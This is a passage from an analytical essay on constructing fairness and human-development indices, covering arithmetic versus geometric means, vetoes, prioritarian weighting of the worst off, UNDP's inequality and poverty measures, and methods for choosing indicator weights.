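Anand wants UNDP to go back to the arithmetic mean. He thinks an extra year of life should add the same amount to the index in every country, not more where people are richer and better educated. Fleurbaey (2018), in *On Human Development Indicators*, answers that a year of life is better for someone who is healthy and not poor. He argues that an extra year can add less to Zimbabwe's index than to Italy's and still be more urgent, because Zimbabweans are worse off. That urgency is taken into account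 at a later stage, when someone combines the countries' scores into an assessment of the world and gives priority to the worst off. UNDP publishes the scores but doesn't combine them in this way.

Fleurbaey's distinction is a good answer to Anand's complaint about comparisons between countries. It doesn't help with Ravallion's 52 cents, though, because that figure is an exchange rate between incomes and lives within Zimbabwe, and giving Zimbabwe priority over Italy doesn't change it.

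UNDP has kept the geometric mean, but the lower goalpost for income is now $100. The calculation used for Zimbabwe puts the value of a year of life in Benin, where income is $3,806 a head, at about $340. An arithmetic mean with the current goalposts would put it at about $390. The choice between the two means therefore has little effect on this trade-off for a country well above the lower goalposts. Ravallion's most striking figure depended on both the geometric mean and Zimbabwe's income being close to the lower goalpost at the time.

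### Penalties for imbalance

Another way to limit compensation is to take the arithmetic mean and subtract a penalty for uneven results. Italy's official statisticians use one such rule, the adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto index:

score = M − V / M

M is the mean of a country's indicators and V is their variance, so a country that scores the same on every indicator gets no penalty. The index normalises indicators to a scale from 70 to 130, with 100 as a reference value. The three systems score as follows on that scale.

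| System | Mean | Penalty | Score | Score if the scale runs from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 106 | 0 | 106.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 112 | 2.7 | 109.3 | 0.58 |
| C | 112 | 1.8 | 110.2 | 0.62 |

The penalty separates B from C, but on the official scale it is too small to put either behind A. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same formula puts A ahead of B. Adding 70 to every value makes the mean much larger relative to the spread, so dividing by the mean gives a proportionally smaller penalty. Anyone who adopts this index therefore sets the strength of the penalty partly by choosing where the scale starts.

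The Multidimensional Synthesis Indicator lets high scores make up for very little when a country's average achievement is low, and for a good deal when it is high. B and C both average 0.70 and score 0.65 and 0.66 respectively, so both stay ahead of A. This suits the idea that people should first have enough of everything, but it is a poor fit for political rights, because B's prosperity raises its average and so makes its lack of political voice count less.

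### Vetoes and accidental zeros

A veto stops high scores on other indicators from making up for a score below a stated limit. In some versions of ELECTRE, a family of methods that compare alternatives in pairs, one country cannot rank above another if it is too much worse on any single indicator. A simpler rule caps the combined score at a level set by the failing indicator.

If a country fails a threshold, Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend giving it the lowest score rather than excluding it from the ranking. They warn that a government might otherwise fail on purpose to avoid a bad ranking.

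With a geometric mean, a zero on one indicator also makes the overall score zero, however high the other scores are. Whether this is reasonable depends on what zero means. If the goalposts are the lowest and highest values in the data, the worst performer on each indicator gets 0 even if its result is tolerable. Among the three invented systems, B would get 0 for political voice and C would get 0 for material security. A, which is never far behind, would get 0 for both education and equal treatment in court. All three systems would therefore have an overall score of 0.

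Under the geometric mean, a score of zero on one indicator also hides progress on the others. In Anand's example, a country scores 0.5 for health, 0.4 for education and 0 for income. Raising health to 0.8 lifts the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at 0. Even a country that scores slightly above zero on one indicator can find it almost impossible to improve its position through the others. Anand reports Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years in 2010 to match the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo.

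Index builders often replace zeros with small positive numbers so that a single zero does not make the geometric mean zero, but the result then depends heavily on the number they choose. For its Gender Inequality Index, UNDP treated parliaments without any women as having 0.1 per cent women, and Anand asks why it did not choose 0.01 per cent. If three indicators are at 0.8 and a fourth is at zero, replacing the zero with 0.01 gives a geometric mean of 0.27, while replacing it with 0.0001 gives 0.08.

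Fleurbaey accepts that the geometric mean is sensitive near zero and concludes that index builders should choose the zero more carefully. The zero should mark a situation so catastrophic that success on other indicators no longer matters, such as lives so short that no income could make up for them. UNDP's lower goalpost for schooling doesn't meet this test. UNDP sets it at zero years because societies can subsist without formal education, but that is a reason to think that a country without schools has not reached the point where nothing else matters. Fleurbaey suggests placing the zero at a negative number of years, to allow for what children learn from their families.

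Someone who wants a veto should therefore state the limit and defend it. They must also combine the indicators in a way that prevents high scores on other indicators from making up for a score below the limit. If they set every political voice score below 0.3 to zero and then take an arithmetic mean, B's overall score drops from 0.70 to 0.65, which is still higher than A's.

### A comparison of 17 methods

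Da Silva Vieira and colleagues tested how much these choices matter by applying 17 methods to ten fictitious countries. Each country had values for five indicators: carbon dioxide emissions, material footprint (the raw materials a country's consumption requires), life expectancy, education and income. They gave one country the worst values on both environmental indicators and another the worst on all three social indicators. They compared each method's ranking with the ranking by unweighted average.

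Thirteen of the other 16 methods had rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 with the unweighted average. The table shows some of these and the three exceptions.

| Method | Correlation with the unweighted average |
|---|---|
| Adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto index | 0.99 |
| Geometric mean | 0.97 |
| Weighted average with chosen weights | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.88 |
| PROMETHEE | 0.75 |
| Data envelopment analysis | 0.56 |
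| Principal component analysis | 0.55 |

PROMETHEE compares countries in pairs and converts the differences into degrees of preference. In this test it also used unequal weights, including 0.30 for emissions and 0.15 each for education and income. Its correlation with an average that used the same weights was 0.90, so much of its disagreement with the unweighted average came from the weights. The other two exceptions derive their weights from the data. Principal component analysis bases them on how the indicators vary together, and data envelopment analysis gives each country the weights most favorable to its score.

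The ranks of the two countries with extreme profiles changed the most. Principal component analysis gave the environmental indicators negative weights because they were negatively correlated with the social ones, and therefore ranked the country with the worst environmental record first. Data envelopment analysis tied the country with the worst social record for first with three others, because it could give no weight to the indicators on which that country did badly. Under the other methods, the country with the worst environmental record ranked between sixth and tenth, and the one with the worst social record between fifth and tenth. The ranks of the other eight countries rarely differed by more than two or three places across these remaining methods.

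The label "non-compensatory" can be a poor guide to how a method treats very low scores. Copeland's rule counts how many other countries each country beats on a majority of indicators. It is non-compensatory in a strict sense because it ignores the sizes of the differences. Yet it placed the country with the worst environmental record sixth, while the geometric mean put it joint last. That country did well on the social indicators, and Copeland's rule takes no account of how badly it did on the others. The median can also be unaffected by a very low score. B's median is 0.85, the highest of the three systems, and would stay at 0.85 if political voice fell to zero.

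Da Silva Vieira and colleagues therefore suggest testing a method on two made-up profiles with the same arithmetic mean. In their test, one profile scored 0.4 on all five indicators, while the other scored 1 on the two environmental indicators and 0 on the three social ones. The uneven profile kept all of its score under the arithmetic mean, 46 per cent under the Multidimensional Synthesis Indicator, and none under the geometric mean or the minimum. Under the adjusted Mazziotta–Pareto index, it kept 90 per cent on the official scale, or 62 per cent if the scale was shifted to start at zero.

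The high correlations do not show that the choice of rule rarely matters. Because the dataset has only ten countries, da Silva Vieira and colleagues advise against interpreting differences in correlation smaller than about 0.1, and most of the gaps among the 13 methods are smaller than that. The correlations are also high partly because most of the countries in the dataset they built are fairly balanced. The three invented systems A, B and C are much less balanced, and their rankings by arithmetic mean and by minimum have a correlation of −0.87. Both datasets illustrate how the rules work, but neither can show how often real political systems resemble B.

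The test is still a useful model for anyone building a measure with real data. If a country's rank hardly changes across defensible methods, da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend using the simplest transparent rule. If it changes a lot, they want the builder to publish the range of ranks, explain the choice of rule and show the separate indicators.

### When compensation is acceptable

Compensation is easiest to defend between indicators that measure similar things. UNDP takes an arithmetic mean of two schooling indicators, the years that adults have completed and the years that children can expect. Many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are keen to get every child through school, and UNDP thinks progress with children should fully make up for the adults' low schooling. Two indicators of how quickly courts hear cases could reasonably compensate for each other too.

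It can also be acceptable for a high score on one indicator to make up for a low score on another when the two measure quite different goods, if everyone has enough of both. A country that spends a little more on universities and a little less on hospitals than its neighbour is not necessarily less fair. A measure that penalised every difference between the two indicators would lower the country's score for a reasonable political choice.

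The case for limiting compensation is stronger when people lack something they need. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues draw on theories of human need, which hold that income cannot fully make up for poor health or social isolation. One reason may be that the value of one good can depend on another. Fleurbaey points out that economists often calculate the value of a life by multiplying its length by the quality of each year, so more income does nothing for someone with no time to enjoy it. Similarly, Liebig's law of the minimum in agronomy holds that the scarcest nutrient limits a crop's growth. Fairness indicators may depend on each other too. For example, the right to a trial is worth less to a defendant who cannot read the charges. A farmer can test Liebig's law by weighing the harvest, but no such measurement can show which value of p is right for fairness.

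Rights raise a different problem. Suppose a government saves money by convicting some defendants without a hearing and spends it on clinics. The clinics may help far more people than the courts have wronged, but better health care for other people doesn't answer the defendants' complaint. The geometric mean would count the loss more heavily than the arithmetic mean if the courts already scored badly, but a large enough improvement in health could still cancel it. Someone who thinks that no improvement in health could justify such convictions needs a veto rather than either mean.

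However, a veto on every shortfall would be too strict. All courts make mistakes, and reducing them costs money that could pay for clinics. A minimum standard, such as a hearing and a lawyer for every defendant, is more realistic. Once a country meets it, further improvements in the courts can be weighed against improvements elsewhere.

The standard should apply to individuals where the data allow, as in the European Union's indicator of poverty and social exclusion. This indicator counts anyone who meets at least one of three conditions: having a low income, being severely deprived, or living in a household with very little work. A severely deprived person is therefore counted even if they have a secure job, which could offset the deprivation in an average.

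Scoring a system only by its lowest indicator ignores too much, even when the aim is to protect rights and needs. A system with 0.2 on all four indicators would tie with B, which is far better on three of them and no worse on the fourth. Raising the lowest indicator from 0.20 to 0.21 would count for more than raising all the others from 0.3 to 0.9. The minimum is also more sensitive than the unweighted average to errors in the lowest indicator. If the lowest of four indicators is wrong by 0.02, the minimum is usually wrong by the same amount, but the unweighted average is wrong by only 0.005.

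Da Silva Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that limiting compensation between indicators is a moral position that others may reject. A utilitarian, for example, may care more about total well-being than about balance. Anyone who thinks that high scores elsewhere can make up for many smaller shortfalls, but not for some failures, has reason to combine a minimum standard with an average. A simple way to do this is to score a system by its unweighted average if every indicator reaches the standard, and by its lowest indicator if not.

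| Minimum standard | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.70 | C, A, B |
| 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | A, C, B |

B comes last under both standards because of its score for political voice. C comes first or second depending on whether 0.3 for material security counts as enough, and its overall score is 0.30 under one standard and 0.70 under the other. To choose a standard, the builder would have to find out how C's poorest citizens live and decide what a just society owes them.

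## Should the worst off count for more, and how does that differ from weighting an indicator?

Prioritarianism is the best-known view on which the worst off count for more. The arguments for it are about people's lives, although its formulas look much like those that limit how far a high score on one indicator can make up for a low score on another.

### Priority to people who are worse off

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to the view in a 1991 lecture, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) recounts. He used Thomas Nagel's case of a parent deciding where the family will live. One child is healthy and would do better in the suburbs, but the other has a serious illness and would get treatment in the city. Parfit assigned numbers to the children's well-being.

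| Choice | Healthy child | Ill child | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Suburb | 25 | 9 | 34 |

A utilitarian adds up well-being and chooses the suburb. Nagel thought moving to the city would be an egalitarian decision, but Parfit offered another reason for it. If benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, a gain of 1 for the ill child might outweigh a gain of 5 for the healthy one.

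This reason does not assume that inequality is bad in itself. If it were, making the healthy child as ill as the other would be an improvement in one respect, even though it would help nobody. Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection to egalitarianism. Prioritarians avoid it because they care about how badly off people are, not about the gap between them. Parfit compared the badly off to people high on a mountain, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

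The standard formula passes each person's lifetime well-being, w, through a function g before adding up the results:

value = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function is concave, meaning it rises more and more slowly, as the square root does. Raising one person's well-being from 4 to 9 adds 1 to the sum of square roots. Raising someone else's from 16 to 25 also adds 1, although the gain in well-being is nearly twice as large.

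With any such function, moving a fixed amount of well-being from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it narrows the gap between them. Economists call this the Pigou–Dalton principle. Utilitarians reject it because the transfer leaves total well-being unchanged.

### Priority by rank

Buchak, in *Relative Priority*, gives extra weight to people who are worse off than others, whatever their absolute level. Suppose three people have 100, 200 and 300 units of well-being, and the weights are 5 for the worst off, 3 for the next and 1 for the best off. The score is 5 × 100 + 3 × 200 + 1 × 300 = 1,400. If all three had 200, the score would be 1,800, although total well-being is 600 in both cases. Buchak compares a society to a chain. An engineer can think a chain is only as strong as its weakest link without thinking that uneven links are bad in themselves. Similarly, Buchak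 holds that the well-being of the worse off matters more to how well a society is doing than that of the better off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an odd consequence of rank weights with three people and weights of 3, 2 and 1. In the example, a choice affects Able and Baker but not Rick.

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Able | 50 | 54 |
| Baker | 100 | 90 |
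| Score if Rick has 70 | 390 | 392 |
| Score if Rick has 10 | 230 | 228 |

The second option ranks higher if Rick has 70 and lower if he has 10. Able is the worst off of the three when Rick has 70 but not when Rick has 10, so Able's gain counts for less in the second case. Parfit objected to a similar feature of average utilitarianism, arguing that research on the ancient Egyptians cannot be relevant to whether someone should have a child today. Buchak replies that what is best for Able and Baker is a different question from what is best for all three, so the answers can differ. This reply is coherent, but someone still has to decide whose good to consider. The problem does not arise with the concave formula, because Rick adds the same amount to both options.

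The extreme form of priority is leximin, which ranks outcomes by the well-being of the worst-off person, breaks ties by that of the second worst off, and so on. Suppose thousands of people have a serious chronic illness, and one of them also gets headaches. A drug could either cure everyone else or stop this person's headaches from becoming slightly worse. Leximin ranks the second outcome higher. Few people would accept that, which is a reason to prefer a milder form of priority.

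### Position and name

All these rules are symmetric across people, a property economists call anonymity. Buchak uses this property to answer the worry that rank weights make some people matter more than others, since anyone in last place would get the largest weight.

Pattanaik, Reddy and Xu (2011) adopt anonymity in *On measuring deprivation and living standards of societies in a multi-attribute framework*, but note that it would be unreasonable for a measure meant to show extra concern for women, ethnic minorities or members of a lower caste. Such a measure would favour people because of their group, so a woman would keep her extra weight even if she were well off.

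The same contrast applies to indicators. Suppose material security has a fixed weight of 0.4 and the other three indicators have 0.2 each. B then scores highest, at 0.74, because it is prosperous, followed by C at 0.62 and A at 0.60. If the weight of 0.4 instead went to whichever indicator is lowest, it would go to political voice in B and to material security in C.

Swapping B's values for material security and political voice, so that its people are poor but have a say, lowers its score with the fixed weights from 0.74 to 0.60. If the weights depend on position, the swap doesn't change the score. Giving poverty a larger weight in every society therefore requires an argument about poverty in particular, while giving the lowest indicator a larger weight requires a reason why a low value should count for more wherever it occurs.

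### From people to indicators

One way to apply Buchak's formula to the four indicators is to use weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, from lowest to highest.

| System | Indicators from lowest to highest | Rank-weighted average | Unweighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.2, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.3, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

C now comes first and B last, but the gaps are so small that slightly different weights would change the order. If the lowest indicator has weight w and the other three share the rest equally, A overtakes B when w exceeds 0.4 and overtakes C when w exceeds about 0.44.

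Adding up the square roots of the indicators, which is equivalent to a generalised mean with p = 0.5, ranks the systems C, B, A. The square root gives an indicator more weight the lower it is, whereas rank weights depend only on the order, so an indicator at 0.79 gets a weight of 0.4 even if the other three are all at 0.80.

The same formulas can be applied to indicators, but the moral argument for them does not carry over. The legal scholar Matthew Adler, a leading defender of prioritarianism, bases it on people's claims. When two outcomes are possible, each person has a claim to the one in which they are better off. If two people stand to gain the same amount, the worse-off one has the stronger claim. The citizens of B who lack political voice have claims, but the indicator does not. The strength of those claims depends on how the citizens' lives are going in other ways, which the figure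 of 0.2 does not measure.

Giving priority to the lowest indicator can even work against the worst-off person. Suppose a society consists of two people.

| | Education | Health | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Second person | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

The government can raise either the first person's health or the second person's education by 0.2. If the lower indicator has a weight of two thirds, the society's score rises from 0.40 to 0.47 in the first case and to 0.43 in the second. This weighting therefore favours helping the first person, who is better off. A prioritarian who averages each person's health and education would help the second person. The unweighted average rises to 0.50 either way, so it at least does not favour the better-off person.

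Deciding what counts as low is also a problem. The philosopher John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism. If a prioritarian adds up the square roots of well-being, a utilitarian could say that the square roots are the true measure of well-being and get the same ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a measure of well-being should be plausible independently of the ranking it leads to. Fairness indicators seldom have a scale that can be justified in this way. Which indicator is lowest depends on the goalposts used to scale them, and taking an indicator's square root could equally be giving priority to low values or correcting a badly chosen scale.

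An index builder could instead argue that fairness, like a chain, is only as strong as its weakest part. Liebig's law makes the same point about plant growth, which is limited by the scarcest nutrient. This argument concerns how the parts of fairness depend on one another, so it would apply even in a society where everyone was equally well off. Extra weight for the lowest indicator is therefore best understood as a way to limit how far high scores on other indicators can make up for a low one, and it has to be defended on that basis. Priority to the worst off, by contrast, requires information about individuals.

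### When the same people lose out on everything

Foster and Lokshin's example of two people and two goods shows what that information adds. The table calls its two situations X and Y.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First person's goods | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Second person's goods | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Average of each good | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Average of each person's goods | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |
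| Mean square root of people's averages | 0.71 | 0.50 |

The order of the steps and the square root both matter here. If an analyst takes the square root of each good before averaging within each person, X and Y both score 0.5. They also both score 0.5 if the analyst averages each person's goods and then takes an ordinary average across people, so the unweighted average cannot distinguish X from Y, however the analyst calculates it.

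Pattanaik and colleagues prove that this problem affects every method that first summarises each good across people, if the method meets two modest conditions. It must treat people alike, and it must give a worse overall result to a society that does worse on one good and no better on any other.

1. Suppose the method ranks X and Y differently. The first good is distributed in the same way in both, so the difference must come from the summary of the second good. The method must therefore summarise (0, 1) differently from (1, 0).

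2. Now give both people the first good in full. X becomes (1, 0) for the first person and (1, 1) for the second, while Y becomes (1, 1) and (1, 0). The two people have simply changed places, so a method that treats people alike must rank the situations equally.

3. But the summaries of the second good still differ, while those of the first good are the same. By the other condition, the method must rank the situations differently, which is a contradiction.

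No choice of weights or p at the second stage can solve this. Pattanaik and colleagues include UNDP's Human Poverty Index among the affected measures. Dutta, Pattanaik and Xu (2003), in *On Measuring Deprivation and the Standard of Living in a Multidimensional Framework*, had already found that the two orders of aggregation are guaranteed to agree only under extremely strict conditions.

Whether Y is worse than X, as it naturally seems, depends on how the goods interact. Cold weather does more harm to someone who is underfed, so shelter is worth more to a person without enough food. Pattanaik and colleagues call such goods substitutes. Moving shelter from the well fed to the hungry then helps the worse-off person more than it harms the other. With complements, a good is worth more to someone who already has the other one, as a book is to someone who can read. Giving the book to someone who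 cannot read helps the worse-off person very little, and the overall judgment is unclear. Economists have studied exchanges of this kind since a 1982 article by Atkinson and François Bourguignon.

A builder who limits how far one good can make up for another within each person's life can therefore reverse the ranking. If each person's score is the geometric mean of their goods, both people in X score 0, while in Y one scores 1 and the other 0. Y then ranks higher, even if the builder takes the square root of each person's score before combining them. Strict limits on compensation can thus conflict with concern about clustered disadvantage.

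In their book *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit give a further reason to worry about clustering. They call a disadvantage corrosive if it leads to others, as when illness costs someone a job and then a home, and they want governments to break up such clusters. This may justify giving extra attention to particular disadvantages because of their effects on the rest of a person's life, which researchers can investigate.

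### Two UNDP measures

Alkire and Foster (2010), in *Designing the Inequality-Adjusted Human Development Index (HDI)*, proposed adjusting the index with an inequality measure from Atkinson's family. If A is the measure UNDP uses, multiplying the ordinary mean across people by 1 − A gives the geometric mean. This amounts to using the logarithm as the concave function, so the adjustment gives priority to people with low amounts of each good.

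In the 2023 figures from UNDP (2025), the adjustment lowers Iceland's index by 5.0 per cent and Norway's by 6.3 per cent, mostly because of income inequality. It lowers Nepal's by far more. An unweighted average of national figures would not show any of these differences.

A geometric mean is zero if anyone has nothing, so UNDP adds one year to everybody's schooling before measuring inequality. For two people with 0 and 8 years, this gives an A of 0.40. Adding a tenth of a year instead would give 0.78. How much priority the measure gives to people who never went to school therefore depends heavily on the size of this technical correction.

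Pattanaik and colleagues' result applies to this index because UNDP adjusts each dimension separately. UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index, which uses Alkire and Foster's method, starts with households instead. UNDP records whether each household is deprived on ten indicators, such as nutrition, school attendance and drinking water, and adds up the weights of the indicators on which the household is deprived. It counts people as poor if their household's score is at least one third. The index is the share of people who are poor (the headcount ratio) multiplied by their average score (the intensity of poverty).

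For X and Y, suppose each good has a weight of one half and a value of 0 counts as a deprivation. The result then depends on the score at which people count as poor.

| Score needed to count as poor | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Two thirds | 0 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |

With the lower line, everyone in X is poor with moderate intensity, while half the people in Y are poor with the highest possible intensity. A reader who sees the two components can tell X from Y, but the product of the components is the same for both. With the higher line, nobody in X is poor.

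The index also gives no extra weight to the most deprived of the poor. Nutrition has a weight of 1/6, so ending malnutrition for someone deprived on every indicator lowers that person's score from 1 to 5/6. For someone deprived only in nutrition and school attendance, it lowers the score from 1/3 to 1/6. That person no longer counts as poor, so the whole 1/3 drops out of the calculation. Helping the less deprived person therefore improves the index by twice as much, which is the opposite of what a prioritarian would want.

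### How much priority?

Critics can object that the amount of priority is arbitrary, since prioritarians could rank outcomes using any concave function, whereas utilitarians have only one formula. The choice of function affects the result even in Nagel's case.

| Formula | City (20, 10) | Suburb (25, 9) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 34 | Suburb |
| Sum of square roots | 7.63 | 8.00 | Suburb |
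| Sum of logarithms | 5.30 | 5.42 | Suburb |
| Minus the sum of reciprocals | −0.1500 | −0.1511 | City |
| Lowest level | 10 | 9 | City |

With Parfit's numbers, moving to the city is the better choice only if the worse off get a good deal of priority. If we use rank weights, the ill child would have to count more than five times as much as the healthy one. Someone may accept that the worse off deserve priority and still think the family should live in the suburbs.

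An unweighted average also makes this choice, by setting the amount of priority at zero. Still, the objection shows that accepting prioritarianism is not enough to determine a ranking. Whoever builds the measure also has to decide how large a gain to a better-off person would outweigh a given loss to a worse-off one.

People's judgments about such exchanges are one possible guide. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked people to choose the best compromise among health policies that affected three groups of equal size. One policy might cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger sum (203 against 153), but the second has the larger product (132,651 against 10,201). When one policy had the larger sum and another had the larger product, participants strongly preferred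 the one with the larger product.

Ranking by the product is the same as ranking by the sum of logarithms, so this is evidence that people favour some priority to the worst off. It is weaker evidence of how much priority they favour, because choosing by the lowest outcome would also have favoured $51 for everyone, and the word "compromise" may have encouraged people to look for balance. Earlier experiments that Moore and colleagues cite found that people preferred maximising the total to maximising the lowest outcome. Together, the results suggest something between the unweighted average and leximin, which is a wide range. The participants were also judging benefits to groups of people, so their answers do not show how far a low value should count against a system when the values are indicators.

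### Priority when the outcome is uncertain

Another objection is that, when outcomes are uncertain, prioritarianism can violate ex ante Pareto, the principle that one policy is better than another if it offers everyone better prospects. Suppose a policy gives Carlie 80 and Dave 20 if a coin lands heads, and the reverse if it lands tails. The alternative gives each 46 for certain. If a prospect is as good for a person as the average well-being it offers, the coin toss is better for both, since each can expect 50 on average. Yet the sum of square roots is 13.4 however the coin lands, and 13.6 for the certain outcome, so a prioritarian would choose the alternative.

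A prioritarian could instead apply the square root to each person's expected well-being, which favours the coin toss. But then the chosen policy is certain to produce a result that the same prioritarian considers worse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every ranking that satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle has one of these problems. The same is true of rank weights and leximin. Utilitarians avoid both problems, but only because they consider (50, 50) no better than (80, 20).

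Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve raise a related objection with a case that involves only one person. Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and has to choose a treatment before she knows which. The treatment for the severe impairment would leave her with a well-being of 4 if the impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The treatment for the slight impairment would leave her with 2 if it is severe and 10 if it is slight. Her expected well-being is higher with the second treatment, 6 against 5.5, but the average square root is higher with the first, 2.32 against 2.29. A prioritarian doctor would therefore give her the treatment with the lower expected well-being, although nobody else has a competing claim.

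Some prioritarians reply that their view applies only to conflicts between people. Others think that helping Anandi is more urgent in the future where she is worse off. Buchak's rank weights avoid the difficulty, because there are no ranks with only one person. Prioritarians can also deny that a risky prospect is as good as its average. If risk makes a prospect worse for a person, and the function describing this is the same as the prioritarian's g, the concave formula no longer violates ex ante Pareto.

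These objections matter less for a published index than for a government choosing a policy, since an index ranks results that have already occurred. They matter even less for priority between indicators, because an indicator has no prospects for a rule to ignore unfairly.

### Whose weights?

Assessing each person's life as a whole requires weights for the different goods, and people want different things. Fleurbaey and Trannoy (2003), in *The impossibility of a Paretian egalitarian*, show that two attractive principles then conflict. The first is that a transfer cannot make things worse if the giver has more of every good than the recipient both before and after it. The second, weak Pareto, is that a situation everyone prefers is better. No ranking satisfies both if at least two people have different preferences.

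Suppose, for example, that Ana and Ben each receive units of health care and schooling. Ana values a unit of health care twice as much as a unit of schooling, and Ben does the reverse.

| Situation | Ana's care and schooling | Ben's care and schooling | Value to Ana | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 and 2 | 15 and 9 | 26 | 33 |
| 2 | 13 and 5 | 14 and 6 | 31 | 26 |
| 3 | 8 and 16 | 1 and 13 | 32 | 27 |
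| 4 | 5 and 15 | 4 and 14 | 25 | 32 |

In situation 1, Ben has more of both goods than Ana, and a transfer from him to her leads to situation 2, which is therefore at least as good. Both people prefer situation 3 to situation 2, so situation 3 is better. In situation 3, Ana has more of both goods, and a transfer from her to Ben leads to situation 4, which is therefore at least as good as situation 3. But both people prefer situation 1 to situation 4, so the ranking is circular.

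An unweighted average avoids the circle because it ignores what Ana and Ben want. Each situation contains 38 units in total, so all four tie, even though both people prefer situation 3 to situation 2. Unequal weights that are the same for everyone would break the tie but still override somebody's preferences. The conflict is no reason to go back to equal weights, because it affects any measure that applies the same weights to everyone, with or without priority to the worst off.

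The two principles are compatible if everyone has the same preferences. They are also compatible for two people when the total amount of each good is fixed, but not for three or more. Fleurbaey and Trannoy construct a ranking that respects unanimous preferences and keeps a weaker concern for people who have less of everything. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, similarly concludes that theories of fair division can partly preserve the idea that someone with more of every good is better off.

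Common weights are easier to defend when nobody knows people's preferences, or when it would be wrong to rely on them. Fleurbaey and Trannoy give the example of a black market in kidneys, which provides some information about how much money poor people would accept for a kidney. Few would want an assessment of social welfare to use that information. Political voice in B may be similar. If its citizens say they would give up the vote for a little more income, that may be because they have never had a vote that made any difference.

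## Can unequal weights on the indicators be justified, and how much do they change the ranking?

*Weights in Multidimensional Indices of Well-Being* (Decancq and Lugo, 2010) sorts the methods used to set common weights for everybody into three classes. Data-driven weights depend only on the figures in the dataset, so they can change when a country's health figures change, even if nobody's values do. Normative weights depend only on judgments about how much each dimension should count. Hybrid weights combine the figures with people's own valuations, which can be inferred, for example, from what makes them satisfied with their lives.

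David Hume argued that facts alone never imply what ought to be. This is a problem for data-driven weights, because it means that data can't show that health should count twice as much as income. Normative weights avoid this problem, but they require someone's judgments, which the builder of the measure then imposes on people who disagree. Equal weights are also normative, so they share this difficulty.

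### Weights from the data alone

The most common statistical method is principal component analysis. It replaces the indicators with an equal number of uncorrelated variables, each a weighted sum of the indicators. The first captures as much of the variation in the data as a single weighted sum can, and index builders often use its coefficients as their weights.

Suppose material security and education have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and none with political voice, and all three have the same variance. The first principal component then accounts for 53 per cent of the total variance. It gives material security and education equal coefficients and political voice a coefficient of zero, so a country could abolish elections without lowering its score. Political voice gets no weight because it is uncorrelated with the other two, but that is a reason to measure it separately.

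Unless the builder standardises the indicators, the method gives the most weight to whichever varies most. Car ownership, for example, may vary far more between countries than how often the police torture suspects, but that doesn't make it more important.

People who use the method often want to avoid double counting when indicators overlap. Decancq and Lugo point out that correlation between dimensions may itself be something to judge. For Walzer, it matters a great deal whether the same people lead in every sphere, and correcting for the correlation may discard evidence of whether they do.

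Another data-driven method, proposed by Meghnad Desai and Anup Shah in 1988, weights each deprivation by the share of people who do not suffer it, on the grounds that lacking something feels worse when nearly everyone else has it. Luxuries therefore count for little, because most people lack them. But if a country takes the weights from its own figures without rescaling them, its measured deprivation can fall as a deprivation becomes more common. If a share d of the population lacks heating, the weight is 1 − d, and heating adds d(1 − d) to the country's measured deprivation. That is 0.09 if 10 per cent go without, 0.25 if half do, and 0.09 again if 90 per cent do.

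Benefit-of-the-doubt weighting is meant to answer the charge of paternalism by giving each country the weights most favourable to it. A program searches for the weights that maximise the country's score as a share of the best score any country would get with the same weights. The table shows the result for the three invented systems.

| System choosing | Its most flattering weights | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
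|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half on material security, half on political voice | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | All on material security | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| C | All on political voice | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Each system comes first under its own weights, so all three get the top score of 1 and the method cannot rank them. Builders can prevent this by setting a high enough minimum weight for every indicator. The systems still tie with a minimum of 0.05, but with a minimum of 0.15 the best A can do is 0.60 against 0.64 for B and C, so it gets 0.94 and comes last. Setting the minimum requires the kind of value judgment that the method was supposed to avoid. Decancq and Lugo also object that a country may do well on a dimension because success there came easily rather than because its people value it.

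### Asking specialists

One of the two main ways to get weights from experts is budget allocation, in which each expert divides a fixed number of points among the dimensions. Massimiliano Mascherini and Bryony Hoskins asked 27 sociologists, political scientists, policy makers and educationalists to do this for a European index of active citizenship, and used the median answers.

The analytic hierarchy process asks experts to compare dimensions in pairs. An expert might think power twice as important as money, and money three times as important as health. If she is consistent, she also thinks power six times as important as health, and her weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Real answers are rarely this consistent, so an algorithm calculates compromise weights and measures how inconsistent the answers were.

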